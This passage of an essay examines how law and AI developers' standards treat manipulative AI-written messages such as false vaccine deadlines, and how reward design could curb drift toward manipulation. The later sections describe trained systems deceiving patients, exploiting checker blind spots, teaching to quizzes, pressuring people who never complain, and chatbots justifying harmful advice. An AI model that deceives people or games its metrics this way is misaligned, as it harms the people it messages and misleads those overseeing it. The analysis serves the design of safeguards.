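Suppose a clinic's language model texts patients the earlier false deadline, "Flu shots end this Friday." The first two conditions hold, because the clinic uses the system and the message is false. The third probably holds too, because patients who believe the text are wrong about their options. In the earlier example, 13% of patients responded to a false deadline and 10% to evidence, so about three of every 13 who came would otherwise have stayed away. The clinic could reply that a mistake about a date isn't a serious impairment, since patients still understood what the shot was for.

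The fourth condition is almost certainly not met, because the worst result for nearly all patients is a sore arm. The closest example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The European Commission concludes that it is unlikely to cause significant harm, since the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The Commission doesn't say whether the smokers agreed to the techniques. If the law tolerates influence that people can't even perceive when it is good for their health, it would presumably tolerate a lie about a flu clinic's closing date.

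The answer could depend on the treatment. Overdiagnosis from breast screening is uncommon for any one woman, but the harm can be severe and irreversible, and a false deadline would have rushed her into deciding before she could weigh that risk. It is unclear whether a regulator would call the harm "reasonably likely", because the guidelines set no numerical threshold. Lost trust is a weaker basis for a case. A patient who discovers the lie might later refuse a measles shot for her child, but someone would have to show that the text led to the refusal.

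Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They also measured manipulative techniques directly in their own tests, which they designed to detect harms below the Act's threshold, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. One example would be a false deadline sent to a million people.

Consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, and it bans outright the practice of falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time to rush people into deciding. A pharmacy selling flu shots would probably break this rule with a false Friday deadline, but a public agency that gives them away may not count as a trader.

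A message can fall outside the ban and still not meet the Commission's description of lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives accurate and relevant information, explains what the AI system is for and how it works, and supports people's ability to judge for themselves. Few vaccine reminders meet the requirement to explain the system, since they rarely say how software picked the wording. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is advertising that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. A clinic that texts an anxious mother at three in the morning is doing something very similar, although what it offers is good for her baby.

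### Political messages in Europe and the United States

The ban is poorly suited to political messages. If a chatbot tricks a voter into supporting a candidate, the voter suffers no obvious physical, psychological or financial harm, and the guidelines treat damage to society mainly as something that can compound those harms. A donor who gives €20 because of a fake deadline loses too little for the ban to apply. A system that drained an old man's savings might fall under this ban or a related one on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation.

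The EU's political advertising regulation, which the guidelines summarize, bars campaigns from profiling people for online political ads using sensitive personal data, including ethnicity, health and political opinions. Campaigns can target ads only with data that they collected from the person and that the person explicitly agreed to let them use for this purpose. They must also disclose their targeting methods, including any use of AI. The Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts guessed people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts, a method these rules forbid for political ads.

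Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Developers have to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, and organizations have to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Voters can learn from such a label that a machine is writing to them, but not that a campaign trained it to win votes. The Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings further duties, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadlines for those duties.

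American rules have mostly dealt with impersonation. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent before using them to call mobile phones. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaign ads, saying the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever the technology.

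A California law in force since 2019 comes closer to regulating persuasion. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about both whether it is a bot and the content of its messages, in order to influence a purchase or a vote. The law applies to websites and apps, so it may not cover text messages. A campaign chatbot could disclose that it is an AI, then make people feel guilty until they promise to vote, without breaking any of these American rules.

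### What the developers ask of their own models

AI companies have set stricter standards for their models than the law does. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing people in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

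The disclosure test works well on hidden methods. No clinic would want to tell a patient, "We texted you at three because that's when you give in." One-sided statistics also fail the test, since few doctors would want to add "these are from the best year". The test works less well on open pressure, because a chatbot that nags has nothing to disclose, so the clause about psychological weaknesses has to cover that case. A model may also be comfortable with methods it should reject. The therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings nearly always justified their harmful advice as good for the user.

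OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now based on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Honesty is another, and so is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on models that optimize for "immediate approval". OpenAI considers this a failure to use their abilities where people most need them. A model should also consider how the user might respond after learning more or thinking longer, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of that response as a decision the user has made.

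Mowshowitz also reports that the Spec's red lines haven't changed. The 2025 version ruled out using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode civic participation. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. A vaccine text that is accurate, frightening and good for the reader would be a difficult case.

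Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from advanced models, has included harmful manipulation since September 2025. The concern is a model so good at changing beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings that people could misuse it to cause severe, large-scale harm. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of the company's testing for this risk.

The table applies these standards to two messages that none of the companies or regulators has judged.

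| Standard | Main test | False deadline for a flu shot | Accurate vaccine text timed for when a mother is worn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Does a manipulative or deceptive technique distort a decision and make significant harm likely? | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Anthropic's constitution | Does it exploit a weakness, bypass reason or depend on staying undisclosed? | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
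| OpenAI's Model Spec | Is it honest, and does it help people choose for themselves? | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Could the model's ability to manipulate cause severe harm at scale? | Too small to matter | Too small to matter |

These standards protect patients less than the table suggests. When a clinic asks a model to draft a message, the clinic is the user and the patient is a third party. Anthropic's constitution doesn't treat persuasive writing requested by a user as a lie by Claude, so its limits on such a draft come mainly from the duty to avoid harming others. A clinic can also download an open model and train it to increase uptake, as the research teams did with Llama and Qwen. No outside company's standard then governs what the model learns.

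### Making accuracy a condition

A builder who wants to avoid drift toward manipulation has to change the reward or limit what the system can send. One option is to give no reward for a message that contains a false or unsupported claim, however much it increases uptake. In the closest test, Wei and colleagues penalized simulated prosecutors by a fixed amount per violation, so a lie that raised the juror's belief enough still increased the total reward.

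When a false claim cancels the whole reward, even a poor checker helps. In the clinic example, a checker that catches false deadlines at random needs to catch only about a quarter of them (1 − 10/13 = 23%) to make them less rewarding than evidence. But checkers rarely miss at random. If a tenth of the false deadlines initially use a wording that the checker always misses, that wording keeps its full reward. With the weak penalty (β = 0.01), false deadlines then rise from 5% to about 7% of all messages, and practically all of them use that wording.

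The condition could even push a system away from evidence, because a message full of figures is more likely to fail the check than one without factual claims, which can't fail. If the checker wrongly rejects one in ten accurate evidence messages, the average reward for evidence falls from 0.10 to 0.09. At β = 0.01, that multiplies the ratio of stories to evidence by a further 2.7. Messages that mislead by selecting true facts would also pass the check. A clinic could address both problems by requiring certain facts, such as the size of the benefit and the common side effects, as well as forbidding false claims. Someone would have to keep the list of required facts up to date, and the texts would be longer.

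### Rewarding understanding or later approval

A clinic could instead ask patients a few questions about the vaccine and reward the message for correct answers, whatever the patients decided. This would measure understanding, which an uptake count misses, and it might also take fewer patients to compare messages this way than by attendance. In the Italian trial of a breast screening decision aid, the two versions differed by 7 percentage points in informed choice and about 1 point in attendance. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the difference in informed choice takes about 770 women per version, while detecting the difference in attendance takes about 21,600.

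All 770 of those women have to answer the questions, but fewer than half the women in that trial finished it. A system could also raise its score by teaching only the answers to the quiz, though drawing questions from a large pool would help prevent this. Or it could write texts that discourage people likely to answer wrongly from taking the quiz, and counting unanswered quizzes as failures would help with that. The trials of decision aids used understanding to compare finished materials. Using it to train a model requires much sturdier questions, because training can find and exploit their weaknesses.

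Asking people weeks later whether they are glad about their choice would also reveal decisions they regret once the pressure is off. This resembles the Model Spec's test, from OpenAI, of what people would want on reflection, but it uses the patient's own answer instead of the model's prediction. The clinic would have to ask people who refused the shot too, or the system would be trained only on answers from vaccinated people, who are mostly content.

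Patients' later approval is slow to collect and may be too easy to get. Most people who have a flu shot and feel fine will say they are glad, including those who came because of a false deadline. A follow-up text congratulating them on protecting their family would raise approval further. The original influence can also persist when people reconsider, as it did in the advance directive experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues. It might be better to ask patients whether they approve of the method, after they have read an honest account of how the clinic chose their message.

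### Counting complaints and limiting the choices

The easiest correction is to penalize messages for opt-outs and complaints, since texting software already records them. Meta's ad auction similarly makes an ad less likely to win when people hide or report it. In a health system, such a penalty would discourage nagging, texts at night and crude scare tactics, but it would do little about lies that patients never detect.

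Deciding how heavily to penalize the system for each opt-out is difficult. A clinic might count only the vaccinations it expects to lose. Reminders in the large American flu trials raised uptake by about 2 percentage points, so a patient who opts out and misses the next ten reminders would mean about 0.2 lost vaccinations. With that penalty, a false deadline that got 3 more patients per hundred vaccinated would still count as a net gain unless it caused at least 15 more per hundred to opt out. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to set a larger penalty on ethical grounds. The system could also reduce its penalties by concentrating pressure on people who never complain, and a clinic could make its own figures look better by hiding the opt-out link.

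A vetted message bank limits what the system can send without changing the reward. It is the only one of these measures that health researchers have repeatedly tried with real patients, including in the Australian vaccine trial and the trials that used steps or pills taken as the reward. It keeps out invented figures as long as the people who approve the messages reject them, and the political fundraising emails show that they may not want to. The system can still send an approved message to the wrong person, so reviewers should approve the audience and sending times as well as the wording.

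Limiting vaccine reminders to a bank of approved messages reduces uptake very little, because the best and the average message in the large trials differed by about a percentage point or less. The same limit would be a greater loss for a chatbot, which has to answer questions that nobody anticipated. A clinic could let the chatbot write its own answers without rewarding it for bookings, and use uptake only to choose among approved opening texts.

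A clinic should keep at least one measure out of training, whichever reward it adopts. For example, if the software learns from bookings and an accuracy check, the clinic could quiz a random sample of patients every few months and never use the results for training. Once a system trains on the quiz, a rising score may mean that patients are better informed or only that the model has learned how to raise quiz scores, and the clinic would need a new measure to tell which.
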